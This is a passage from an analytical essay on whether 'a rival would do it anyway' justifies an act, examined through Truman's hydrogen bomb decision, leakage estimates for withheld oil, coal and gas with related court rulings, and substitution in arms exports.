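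Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested that the president invite other countries to join the United States in a solemn pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because no country could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

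In November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable", and that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". The only evidence in their memorandum for the second claim is that such a weapon "may likewise be within the capability of the USSR". That supports the possibility of a Soviet bomb, but the Joint Chiefs treated the bomb as a certainty.

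Strauss (1949) set out a fuller case two days later in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He estimated that the bomb might take only about two years to develop, so a Soviet project that had begun earlier could be nearly finished. He thought that a "government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds and that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise to do so. He also warned that if the United States renounced the bomb and then changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviets might take the reversal as a sign that the Americans meant to attack.

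Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb at a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recounts the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman also needed to know whether the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States held back, how soon, and how much harm an American delay would do. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. A secret order for an all-out effort followed in March.

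### The case for building it

Advocates of the hydrogen bomb were right that the Soviet Union would pursue it whatever the United States did. The physicist Herbert York reviewed both programmes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and found that the two governments had begun high-priority work at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, after studying the weapon seriously for some years. Bundy found no evidence that the Soviet government hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and would have carried on. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked Oppenheimer and Conant about their hope that the Soviets would follow an American example, but was not persuaded. According to Bundy, neither man ever gave solid reasons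 for that hope.

There were also good reasons to fear a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, the Soviets had blockaded Berlin, and war broke out in Korea five months after Truman's decision. York, who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, recalled in a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that America's technological advance had seemed "our only important advantage" over a hostile bloc with nearly half the world's population. Building the bomb unnecessarily would waste money and might speed up an arms race, but the result could be far worse if the United States refused and the Soviets then used a monopoly to threaten Western Europe. Even someone who hoped never to deploy the weapon could want to know whether it was possible, since American defence planning depended on the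 answer.

This is a much better argument than the one for finishing the atomic bomb in 1945, because this time the rival existed. It shows that renouncing the hydrogen bomb unconditionally would probably not have prevented a Soviet one. But to establish that the United States had to start at once, its defenders also need to show that waiting would have been dangerous.

### What waiting would have cost

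The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, called Mike, on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, or 10 megatons. In the same month the Americans tested King, an ordinary fission bomb of half a megaton. The bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 used some fusion, but it yielded only about 0.4 megatons, and its designers could not have scaled it up into the megaton range. The Soviets first tested a bomb comparable to Mike in design in November 1955.

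York asked what would have happened if Truman had accepted the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested their August 1953 bomb on schedule, and that the United States, alarmed, would have responded with a crash programme. If that programme had moved at the pace of the real one, the United States would have had its equivalent of Mike by about April 1956. Better computers and experience from smaller fusion experiments might have brought that forward by several months. York worked out two versions of this scenario, which differ in how quickly the Soviets reach a full hydrogen bomb.

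| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought the later Soviet date more likely because Soviet scientists had learned from Mike that a much better design existed. Hirsch and Mathews, in a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), argue that Mike's fallout could also have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression. British scientists learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled their analysis of Mike's fallout, so it is uncertain whether they learned the secret that way. If York is right, the American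 programme made the Soviet bomb arrive sooner. Restraint would then have delayed the Soviet bomb, an important benefit that the Joint Chiefs overlooked when they claimed that restraint would not *prevent* one.

Even in York's worst case, the Soviets would have led by a few months at most. That would have mattered little, because it usually takes several years to get from a successful test to a large number of usable weapons. In 1955 the United States also had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200 (Wellerstein 2012, *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*), as well as long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. York thought it much less likely than not that waiting would have led to an agreement and avoided the weapons altogether, but he considered that outcome valuable enough to justify a small risk.

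York's reconstruction has a weak point on the American side. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key design in 1951, while physicists were preparing a fusion experiment that the government had ordered in response to the Soviet atomic test. Wellerstein asks whether they would have found it without the crash programme. If the Americans had needed two years longer than York supposed, the Soviets could have led by two years or more. Wellerstein still doubts that even a Soviet monopoly would have been intolerable, given the American stockpile, and that seems right.

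A defender of Truman can also object that York knew how the Soviet tests turned out, while officials at the time did not. In the early 1950s the acting secretary of defence, William Foster, wrote in a paper later published by the State Department that the government had to assume the Russians "may be as far along as we are". Like Compton in 1942, he lacked evidence and assumed that the rival was equally advanced. The objection has some force, but York's conclusion rests mostly on facts the government already had. Before Truman's decision, the advisory committee had pointed out that America could probably detect a test and could retaliate with atomic bombs.

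Bundy accepted York's technical argument but still thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given. He argued that any president would have suffered severe political damage if the United States had unilaterally chosen not to develop the hydrogen bomb and the Soviets had then appeared to succeed. But he objected that nobody had offered Truman a third option, which was to build on Fermi and Rabi's pledge and propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Theoretical work could have continued, and neither side would have had to admit inspectors. If Stalin had refused, or had agreed and then tested, the Americans would probably have found out quickly and could have resumed their own programme from a stronger position than if they had done nothing.

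Stalin might well have rejected the ban that Fermi and Rabi suggested, and Bundy did not claim otherwise. But there is no record that anyone asked either physicist to develop the idea, and Truman's advisers never studied it. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, told Acheson that the first hydrogen bomb test would end the last chance of such a ban. Acheson would not reopen the question, and the test, code-named Mike, took place that November.

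## How much of the withheld fossil fuel is replaced

Because coal and oil companies sell in an open market, economists can estimate how much more a company's rivals would produce if it produced less. The Americans who debated the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, had to guess what a secretive rival would do. Companies often claim that rivals would replace everything they withheld. The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021) describes American producers and their allies arguing that limits on extraction at home would only move production overseas. Market substitution occurs when other producers replace supply that one producer withholds. If they replace all of it, economists call it "perfect substitution".

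In such a market, premise 1 can be partly true, since rivals might replace a third or nine tenths of the withheld fuel. Premise 2, that refusing makes the outcome no better, holds only if they replace all of it or replace enough of it with dirtier fuel.

### The rule for a small producer

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, and one producer withholds 900,000 of them. At the old price, buyers want more oil than sellers offer, so the price rises. The higher price leads other producers to pump more and consumers to use less. The price stops rising when the extra production and the reduced consumption add up to 900,000 barrels a day.

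The split between extra supply from other producers and lower consumption depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. Let e_s be the elasticity of other producers' supply and e_d the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. If e_s is 0.6 and e_d is 0.3, a price rise of 1 per cent brings in about 600,000 extra barrels from other producers and cuts consumption by about 300,000. Together these make up for the 900,000 barrels withheld, so the price rises by 1 per cent. Other producers replace two thirds of the withheld oil, and one third goes unburned.

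The general rule follows in the same way. Let q be the withheld quantity, Q the size of the market and x the proportional rise in price. The market balances when

q = (e_s × x × Q) + (e_d × x × Q).

The last term is the fall in consumption. Dividing it by q gives

share unburned = e_d / (e_s + e_d).

The rest, e_s / (e_s + e_d), is the share that rivals replace, which economists call leakage.

The answer depends on neither q nor Q. A company that withholds a thousandth as much oil moves the price a thousandth as far, but the same share of the oil it withholds goes unburned. A small producer has little effect on the climate because it sells little fuel, but this doesn't imply that rivals would replace a larger share of any fuel it withheld.

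Rivals would replace all of the withheld oil only if e_d were zero or e_s were infinite. If e_d were zero, nobody would use any less oil however expensive it became. If e_s were infinite, rivals would supply any extra amount without needing a higher price. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, consider both implausible for oil. The second could be nearly true if a cartel had plenty of spare capacity and used it to hold the price steady.

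The rule also assumes that the producer would otherwise have sold the fuel. If a field costs more to run than its oil is worth, closing it changes nothing, because it would have closed anyway. For a permanent cut, the relevant elasticities are long-run ones, which are larger than those measured over a few months because drivers need time to replace cars and companies need time to open new fields.

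Harold Hotelling's well-known 1931 model implies that rivals would replace none of the withheld fuel in the long run. It assumes each producer owns a fixed stock, which in most versions the producer eventually sells in full, so a higher price can make rivals sell sooner but not sell more in total. Prest and colleagues reject this result because cheap alternatives to oil may lead rivals to leave some of their stock in the ground, and the price of oil helps determine how much.

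### Estimates for oil

In 2014, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute applied a simple model of this kind to Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada's oil sands (deposits of very heavy oil). Their main case used a supply elasticity of 0.13 and a demand elasticity of 0.2, for which the formula gives 0.2 / 0.33, or about 0.6. The formula applies to added supply as well as withheld supply, and Davis (2014) reports their result as 0.6 barrels of extra consumption for every extra barrel produced.

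They estimated that the pipeline would add between zero and 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The low end allows for the possibility that oil sands companies would produce just as much without the pipeline and move the oil some other way, such as by rail. It does not depend on rival producers replacing the oil. The US State Department had concluded that the pipeline would have no effect on oil sands production.

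The energy analyst Michael Levi objected that the supply elasticity depends heavily on the oil price one assumes. Lazarus and Erickson (2014) accepted this in *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*. Their main case assumed about $101 a barrel. At $65 to $75, the supply elasticity would be about 0.85 and the pipeline would add at most 54 million tonnes. But the State Department's analysis suggested that at those prices the pipeline could have a large effect on oil sands production. Cheap oil therefore strengthens the claim that rivals would replace the oil, but makes it harder to argue that the companies could do without the pipeline.

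Norway produces about 2 per cent of the world's oil. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, estimated what would happen if it produced less. They set the elasticities of oil demand and of supply outside OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, at 0.5 each, and assumed that OPEC would adjust its output to maximise its income. Under these assumptions, other producers replace about 55 per cent of the withheld oil. A further 9 per cent of the saving is lost because some consumers switch to coal or gas. After a small correction for emissions from extraction, withholding oil that would emit one tonne of carbon dioxide reduces global emissions by 0.35 tonnes. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

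| Assumption about the oil market | Cut in global emissions per tonne withheld |
|---|---|
| Main case: OPEC maximises its income | 0.35 |
| OPEC competes like other producers | 0.38 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 |
| Demand is twice as elastic as supply | 0.53 |
| Supply is twice as elastic as demand | 0.20 |
| OPEC keeps the oil price fixed | 0.005 |

Norway's restraint would be practically useless only in the last case. OPEC would have to pump enough extra oil to cancel the whole price rise for as long as Norway held back. It might do that for a while, but anyone who defends Norwegian drilling on this ground needs evidence that OPEC would keep to that policy.

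Fæhn and colleagues also found that replacement offsets part of the benefit of using less oil. If Norwegians burn less, the price falls and people elsewhere burn more, so each tonne of emissions saved in Norway cuts global emissions by 0.68 tonnes. Few people conclude from this that using less petrol is pointless. More of the cut is offset when Norway cuts production, but doing so is often cheaper. In their main case, the cheapest way for Norway to meet a given target for global emissions was to get about two thirds of the reduction from producing less oil.

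Prest and colleagues collected nine published estimates of the supply elasticity of oil and 21 of the demand elasticity. The averages were 0.42 and 0.33, which implies that rivals replace about 56 per cent of withheld oil. To allow for uncertainty, they drew elasticities at random from these studies and combined them with emissions data on 586 oil and gas fields. On average, withholding a barrel saved the equivalent of 220 kilograms of carbon dioxide of the 520 kilograms a typical barrel causes, and the 95 per cent range was 30 to 450 kilograms. For North American oil, the average saving was 240 kilograms. Emissions fell in almost 99 per cent of the 1.53 million simulations.

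That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the highest supply elasticity in their collection is 0.55 and the lowest demand elasticity is 0.12, so no combination of the two would have rivals replacing more than about 82 per cent of the withheld fuel. The simulations show that published elasticities nearly always imply a reduction, but they don't test whether OPEC might defend a fixed price, the one case that eliminated the benefit in the Norwegian study.

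No one can check these estimates directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and producers elsewhere pump half a barrel more for each barrel lost, no one can trace the extra oil to the closure. The result also depends on what other governments do. Stockholm Environment Institute's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits* gives Erickson and Lazarus's range for how much ending new leases on that land would cut emissions in 2030. If countries did little else about climate change, other sources would offset most of the lost production and emissions would fall by as little as 4 million tonnes. The cut could reach 210 million tonnes if fossil fuel supplies were shrinking elsewhere and renewable energy was cheap and plentiful.

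Even so, the main estimates for oil are fairly close together, between about a third and three fifths of the withheld amount. An oil company that claims its production makes no difference is probably wrong by a wide margin. Campaigners who count every barrel left in the ground as a barrel unburned overstate the benefit by a factor of two or three.

### Why coal and gas differ

Demand for oil responds little to price, mainly because cars, lorries and aircraft have had few alternatives to it. Electric vehicles should make demand more responsive. But Prest and colleagues note that electric vehicles would also reduce total demand, which might make it easier for rivals to expand, so the effect on replacement is uncertain.

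Electricity systems can often replace thermal coal, the kind burned in power stations, with gas, wind or solar power. The Harvard economist James Stock told a congressional committee that this makes a large difference in the United States, where 41 per cent of the coal mined in 2018 came from federal leases. Stock (2019), in *Written Statement of James H. Stock*, considered three policies: ending new leases, capping the total emissions from coal mined under new leases, and raising the royalty on federal coal to match the climate damage from burning it. He and two colleagues had found, using a detailed model of the power industry, that other American coal would replace only a little of the lost federal coal. Much of that federal coal comes from the country's cheapest source, the Powder River Basin, which is mostly in Wyoming. Making it scarcer would raise the price of coal and help its cleaner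 competitors. According to the American Economic Association, the higher royalty alone would cut emissions by 260 million tonnes in 2030. Stock acknowledged that the model used data from around 2015 and needed updating because gas and renewable power had become cheaper.

Coal for export is harder to assess because many countries can mine more of it. *Why the drug dealer's defence doesn't work for exporting coal*, in The Conversation, disputes the Australian government's claim that its coal exports make no difference. It points out that most large banks and insurers refuse to support new coal mines anywhere. Rivals would therefore struggle to expand, and replacement might be smaller in the long run than people expect. This argument is reasonable for privately financed mines but applies less to China and India, where state-owned companies do much of the mining.

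Steelmakers use a different product, coking coal, which has fewer substitutes. Demand for it is therefore probably less elastic, so rivals would replace more of any that is withheld.

Researchers have also looked for direct evidence in China's unofficial restrictions on Australian coal between 2020 and 2023. Australia had supplied about 26 per cent of China's imported thermal coal and almost half of its imported coking coal. UQ Gas & Energy Transition Research Centre's *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* describes a study of whether China responded by using less coal or buying it elsewhere. The restrictions are a good test of whether a large buyer can replace one supplier, but a poor one of whether the world would burn as much coal if Australia mined less, because Australian companies kept mining and sold their coal to other countries.

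Withholding natural gas could increase emissions or reduce them. Emissions may rise where power companies burn more coal instead, because a gas power station emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as a coal one for the same electricity. They may fall where companies build wind and solar farms. Leaks complicate the comparison between gas and coal, since gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Fæhn and colleagues left Norwegian gas out of their study because they couldn't tell whether producing less of it would raise or lower global emissions.

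### When the replacement is dirtier

Some producers go further and claim that refusing would make the outcome worse, because their rivals' fuel is dirtier. Let c be the emissions from a unit of the withheld fuel, r the emissions from a unit of its replacement, and L the share that rivals replace. The net saving per unit withheld is c − Lr. This has the same form as H − pR, used earlier for a replacement who may or may not step in, except that L is a share rather than a probability.

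Withholding the fuel therefore increases emissions only if r is more than 1/L times c. If rivals replace 57 per cent of the oil, their oil has to be at least 1.75 times as dirty. Few oils differ that much, because about three quarters of the emissions come from using the fuel rather than producing it. Prest and colleagues put emissions from Canadian oil sands at 650 kilograms a barrel and from light oil at 500, a ratio of 1.3. Even if oil sands were the only replacement for light oil, which is unlikely, rivals would have to replace more than 77 per cent of it before emissions rose. If a country withholds oil sands and average oil, which is cleaner, replaces them, it saves 350 kilograms a barrel.

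Australian coal companies make a similar argument about quality, since power stations need less high-grade coal to produce the same electricity. MACH Energy Australia (2022) sent planning officials a market study to support the expansion of its Mount Pleasant mine in New South Wales. Its consultants had advised that most of the fall in demand for thermal coal by 2050 would be in lower grades. They also advised that the study should assume the company would wash all its coal, which raises the energy content. At the time, however, its product ranged from unwashed coal to a washed grade with about a fifth more energy per kilogram, so the comparison with rivals depended partly on what the company chose to sell. Even if the replacement coal were 10 per cent dirtier, refusing the expansion would raise emissions only if rivals replaced more than 91 per cent of the company's coal.

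### The "drug dealer's defence" in Australia

Critics in Australia call the claim of perfect substitution the "drug dealer's defence". Environmental Law Australia points out that someone on trial for selling drugs can't escape conviction by saying that another dealer would have made the sale. The comparison is unfair to the mining companies in one respect, because criminal law forbids the sale whatever its effect on the total supply of drugs, whereas planning and environmental laws often require an assessment of the effect of approving a mine. Replacement is relevant to that assessment, so a court may have to consider it even if it is no moral defence.

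The leading case in favour of the defence concerned Alpha, a proposed mine in Queensland that would have produced 30 million tonnes of thermal coal a year for 30 years. In 2014 the state's Land Court accepted that power stations would burn as much coal without the mine. But it had serious concerns about groundwater, and recommended that the government either refuse the mine or require further study. Conservationists challenged the court's reasoning on climate change, and Queensland's Court of Appeal dismissed their case in 2016. The following year the High Court, Australia's highest, declined to hear a further appeal.

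The High Court found only that the case "was not a suitable vehicle" for the questions raised, so Environmental Law Australia overstates that court's role when it concludes that the two higher courts in effect approved the defence as lawful. The Court of Appeal's ruling left later decision-makers free to reject the claim on different evidence, as Land Court president Fleur Kingham did in 2022 in a case about Waratah Coal's proposed mine in the same region.

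Alpha's owners did not build the mine in the years after the ruling, apparently because the price of thermal coal was too low. If the mine would have lost money anyway, refusing it would have made no difference to emissions. But that would have been because buyers would not pay enough for the coal to make the mine profitable, not because a rival would have supplied them with the same amount.

The best-known rejection came from New South Wales in February 2019. Gloucester Resources wanted to mine 21 million tonnes of coal, including coking coal, over 16 years at Rocky Hill, near Gloucester. Its expert, Brian Fisher, argued that steelmakers had few substitutes for coking coal and that India and other large countries would need more of it. If Australia did not supply the coal, he said, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and emissions would be at least as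 high.

Brian Preston, chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, first rejected this argument on the evidence. In passages that Environmental Law Australia reproduces, he found it was not certain that other countries would open new mines to replace Rocky Hill. He reasoned that if a rich country like Australia refused a mine, developing countries might do the same. Replacement also depended on prices, supply and demand, and without evidence about these the court could not assume that other coal would replace Rocky Hill's.

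These points refute the claim that emissions would be just as high, which could be true only if the elasticity of demand were practically zero. They don't show that replacement would be small. Fisher had given a good reason to think replacement would be larger for coking coal than for thermal coal, and Preston did not estimate how large it would be.

Preston's second reason was one of principle. He wrote that a mine's unacceptable environmental impact does not become acceptable because another project might cause the same impact; it "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused". This amounts to rejecting premise 3, the principle that conduct is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. However, Preston repeatedly contrasted a definite mine with a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative, so a company that could prove that a particular rival would replace all its coal might argue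 that his reasoning doesn't apply to its mine.

He refused the mine mainly because of its effects on the landscape and on local people, which he held were sufficient grounds on their own. Its emissions were a further reason. The ruling was still influential. In September 2019 the state's planning commission refused the much larger Bylong mine on similar climate grounds and, like him, rejected the market substitution argument.

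Australia's federal courts have been more favourable to the mines. In May 2024 the Full Federal Court dismissed a challenge to decisions by the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, on two mine expansions, one of them at Mount Pleasant. Plibersek had concluded that the mines would not be a substantial cause of harm from climate change, partly because buyers would get coal elsewhere if she refused. The judges held that the law allowed her to reach that conclusion. They did not decide whether she was right about the coal market, and they remarked that the federal environmental statute was poorly suited to addressing climate change.

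Mount Pleasant had more trouble under state law. In July 2025 the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the planning commission had approved the mine's expansion without properly considering how climate change would affect the local area, including the contribution from burning the mine's coal overseas. The case was about what the commission had to consider, so the court did not decide how much of the coal other mines would replace.

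### American and European courts

American courts have examined the claim mainly under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision but not to choose the least harmful option. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit considered leases for 2 billion tons of coal that would extend large mines in Wyoming. The bureau had assumed that power stations would burn the same amount of coal if it refused the leases, so it concluded that refusing them would not change emissions.

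The court found that the bureau had no hard data for this "blanket assertion". It added that the assumption was irrational in any case because it contradicted basic supply and demand: if a large source of cheap coal disappears, the price rises and people burn less. The court was rejecting a factual premise, and it did not hold that perfect substitution would be morally irrelevant if someone could prove it. It told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force.

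In 2020 the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit set aside a federal agency's approval of Liberty, an offshore oil project in Alaska. The agency had concluded that approving the project would produce lower emissions than refusing it, because foreign oil, which was dirtier to produce, would replace the Alaskan oil if the project were refused. But the agency had counted only the rivals' response and ignored much of the consumers' response, since it left out the fall in foreign consumption that would follow from a higher oil price.

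The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in May 2025 with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the effects of the drilling and refining the railway might encourage, because these were separate projects. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how detailed their studies should be.

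*Seven County* did not overrule *WildEarth*, and an agency that assumes perfect substitution without evidence can still lose in court. But an agency may now be able to avoid the question of substitution by treating the burning of coal as an effect of separate power stations. That might be harder to justify for a coal lease than for a railway, since nearly all thermal coal is mined to be burned. *Seven County* also makes a court less likely to overturn an approval, even if it finds a mistake in the agency's analysis.

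In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court held, in a case brought by Sarah Finch about oil wells in Surrey, that planners must assess the emissions from burning the oil before they approve its extraction. Three months later the High Court applied that ruling to a proposed coking coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. The developer had argued that its coal would replace American coal, and the government had approved the mine in 2022 after concluding that it would have a broadly neutral effect on global emissions from steelmaking. The judge, David Holgate, held that the assumption of no net increase in emissions was legally flawed and quashed the permission. His ruling allows a future developer to present evidence of substitution, provided that planners assess it along with the emissions from burning the coal.

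The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in October 2025, in a case about Norwegian licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. It found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights, but said that before authorising oil and gas production, governments must quantify the emissions from burning the fuel, including fuel burned abroad.

Shell argued in a Dutch climate case that competitors would take its place if it cut back. Dutch courts rejected this argument on principle but accepted it on the facts. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the company to reduce emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, including those from the fuels it sold. The court held that Shell was responsible for its own part of the problem even if competitors would take its place.

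An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but doubted that a percentage target for the emissions of Shell's customers would achieve anything. Shell buys large amounts of fuel from other producers and resells it, so it could meet the target by giving up that trade, and another trader would then sell the same fuel. The claim of full replacement is much stronger here than for a mine or an oil field, because a reseller that withdraws takes no fuel off the market. For new production, however, the court thought it reasonable to expect oil companies to consider the harm that further investment in oil and gas fields could do.

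## Whether other suppliers fill the gap in arms sales

Arms exporters, like coal companies, claim that a rival would fill any order they refused. Economists can estimate how much of the coal withheld by one supplier others would replace, based on how supply and demand respond to price. Nobody has a comparable figure for weapons, because governments decide who may sell to whom, and buyers need weapons that work with those they already have. The best evidence comes from what buyers did when a supplier refused.

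### American arms makers in the 1930s

Between September 1934 and February 1936, a US Senate committee under Gerald Nye questioned more than 200 witnesses about the munitions industry. The committee found little evidence, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, that arms makers had conspired to draw the country into the First World War. It did collect a great deal of evidence about how they sold weapons abroad.

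American arms companies had foreign rivals. In 1934, Time described the American companies as very small fry beside Vickers in Britain, Krupp in Germany and Skoda in Czechoslovakia. The Nye Committee (1936) found that nearly all the American companies it investigated had at times resorted to what amounted to bribery. It accepted that this rivalry partly explained their conduct, because foreign companies had apparently often set the level of competition, but it still called the practice highly unethical.

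The committee's evidence fits less well with premise 2, that refusing makes the outcome no better. That premise is most plausible when the number of orders is fixed and refusing only changes who fills them. In South America and China, one sale often led to another. Boeing's agent sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton and wrote that this was "quite a stimulant" to sales to the rival government in Nanking. A Vickers agent who had sold Peru a huge quantity of arms boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much. If another supplier was certain to fill the first order, the second would probably have followed anyway. But if there was some chance that nobody else would fill the first order, refusing it might have prevented both sales.

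Some of the companies also worked to keep the market open to everyone. The committee found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit armaments, but it did find that some had opposed almost all such proposals. When governments discussed controlling the arms traffic in 1924, Colt's Belgian licensee wrote that its general interest was to prevent a plan that every arms-making country might accept, and suggested "lengthening the controversies". A company that opposes a common rule weakens its own argument that restraint would be useless without one.

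### British and American sales to Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing Yemen in March 2015, largely with American and British aircraft. In October 2016, weeks after an air strike on a funeral hall in Sana'a, the House of Commons debated whether Britain should suspend its support. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, said that other Western countries would rapidly fill the space and would sell with "nothing like the same compunctions" (Parallel Parliament, 2016).

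After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Donald Trump said that China and Russia were ready to take the Saudi arms business, according to Fortune's *U.S. Would Be ‘Foolish’ to Scrap Saudi Arms Deals, Trump Says* (2018). In a White House statement the next month, he wrote that cancelling $110 billion of military contracts would make the two countries "enormous beneficiaries". Navy Times (2018) called that figure disputed. Win Without War's *Debunking the Claims in Trump’s Nov. 20 Saudi Arabia/Khashoggi Statement* cites a Reuters report that most of the money consisted of non-binding memorandums of intent. Saudi Arabia had not yet placed most of these orders, so Russia could hardly take them over.

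Trump's argument was also mostly about who would get the money. A moral defence of the sales would need to claim that Yemenis would be no safer if America stopped selling, and he did not claim that.

It matters which of the two men had the right rival in mind, because Britain had little hope of persuading Russia or China to hold back. But the Western countries Johnson mentioned were mostly Britain's allies, and it could have asked them to stop as well. Germany, Denmark and Finland all restricted sales to Saudi Arabia in the autumn of 2018. Johnson's claim about British scruples also looks weaker after a June 2019 ruling by the Court of Appeal. The court held that the government had been licensing these sales unlawfully, because it had not tried to decide whether the coalition had already broken the laws of war. The government resumed licensing in 2020 after reassessing the evidence.

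### Why weapons are harder to replace than coal

An air force can't switch suppliers as easily as a power station, which can usually burn coal from another mine. American F-15s can't be fitted with Russian engines, and the pilots and mechanics have spent years learning to fly and repair them. Win Without War argued on these grounds that Saudi Arabia would be foolish to turn to Russia or China. The group wanted the sales stopped, but others who knew more about the Saudi forces agreed. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, said in 2016 that the Saudi air force could not operate without American and British support.

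Arms purchases also bring political ties. Saudi Arabia depends on the United States for protection, and a large purchase from Russia would have put that protection at risk. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 after it took delivery of a Russian air defence system.

Iran depended on the United States to support the 79 F-14 fighters it had bought before the 1979 revolution. After the revolution, the United States stopped sending parts, and no other country could provide equivalent support. The fleet shrank, but Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling components and making its own.

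Lock-in is weaker for simpler weapons such as tear gas and rifle ammunition, which are much more like coal in that buyers can easily switch suppliers. Hammond therefore had better grounds for saying that Hong Kong could buy its tear gas elsewhere than Trump had for saying that Saudi Arabia could buy its aircraft elsewhere. Armed drones fall in between. When the United States refused to sell them to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both bought Chinese ones.

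Lock-in also takes time to develop. When a country first chooses a fighter jet, several suppliers may be competing, and premise 1 may be true of each. Once the country has chosen, its supplier becomes very hard to replace for the next thirty years. A government that defended the original sale by pointing to its competitors can't use the same argument when it later decides whether to send spare parts and bombs.

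### South Africa after 1963

In 1934 The Harvard Crimson argued that countries unable to buy foreign arms would have to build their own factories, at huge expense, and would hesitate to go to war. South Africa later became a long test of this idea.

The UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa in 1963. Britain and the United States stopped most new sales, and France became the main supplier, selling Mirage fighters, helicopters and submarines. Premise 1, that another supplier will fill the gap, was therefore largely true from 1963 to 1977. In November 1977 the Security Council made the embargo compulsory, and France cancelled the delivery of two submarines and two corvettes that it was building for South Africa.

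South Africa still got some help from abroad. Israel supplied missile boats and later helped rebuild the ageing Mirages. Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, provided the technology for a long-range howitzer and went to prison in the United States for smuggling shells to South Africa. The state arms company, Armscor, produced much of the rest, and by the 1980s South Africa was exporting artillery.

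But no one sold South Africa a new generation of fighters. In Angola in 1987 and 1988, its Mirages faced more modern Soviet-built MiG-23s, and it could no longer count on controlling the air. Historians disagree about how much this affected the war. South Africa therefore found good replacements for guns and armoured vehicles, but poor ones for advanced aircraft. The Crimson was right about the expense, but South Africa went on fighting in Angola for more than a decade after the embargo became compulsory.

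### Germany's refusals

Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Khashoggi's murder, including deliveries it had already licensed. Companies soon looked for ways around the decision. An Italian subsidiary of the German manufacturer Rheinmetall kept making bombs for Saudi Arabia until Italy suspended those exports in July 2019. Airbus began redesigning a military transport aircraft to remove its German parts.

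The Eurofighter Typhoon was harder to redesign. Britain signed a memorandum in March 2018 to sell Saudi Arabia 48 more of them, but German companies make a large part of each aircraft, so Germany could block the sale, and did until January 2024. Saudi Arabia discussed buying French Rafale fighters instead, but in more than five years it ordered none, and no other supplier filled the order. Germany's refusal had less effect on the war in Yemen than on the sale, because Saudi Arabia already had a large air force and Germany soon made exceptions for some joint European projects.

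In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports to Israel of weapons that could be used in Gaza. Renk, a German company that makes transmissions for Israeli armoured vehicles, said it might move this production to the United States. Renk would then have filled the gap itself from another country, so premise 1 might have been true for the German government. But Renk could not have used the premise as a defence, because its own move would have made it true. Germany lifted the restriction in November, before anyone could see how quickly production would move.

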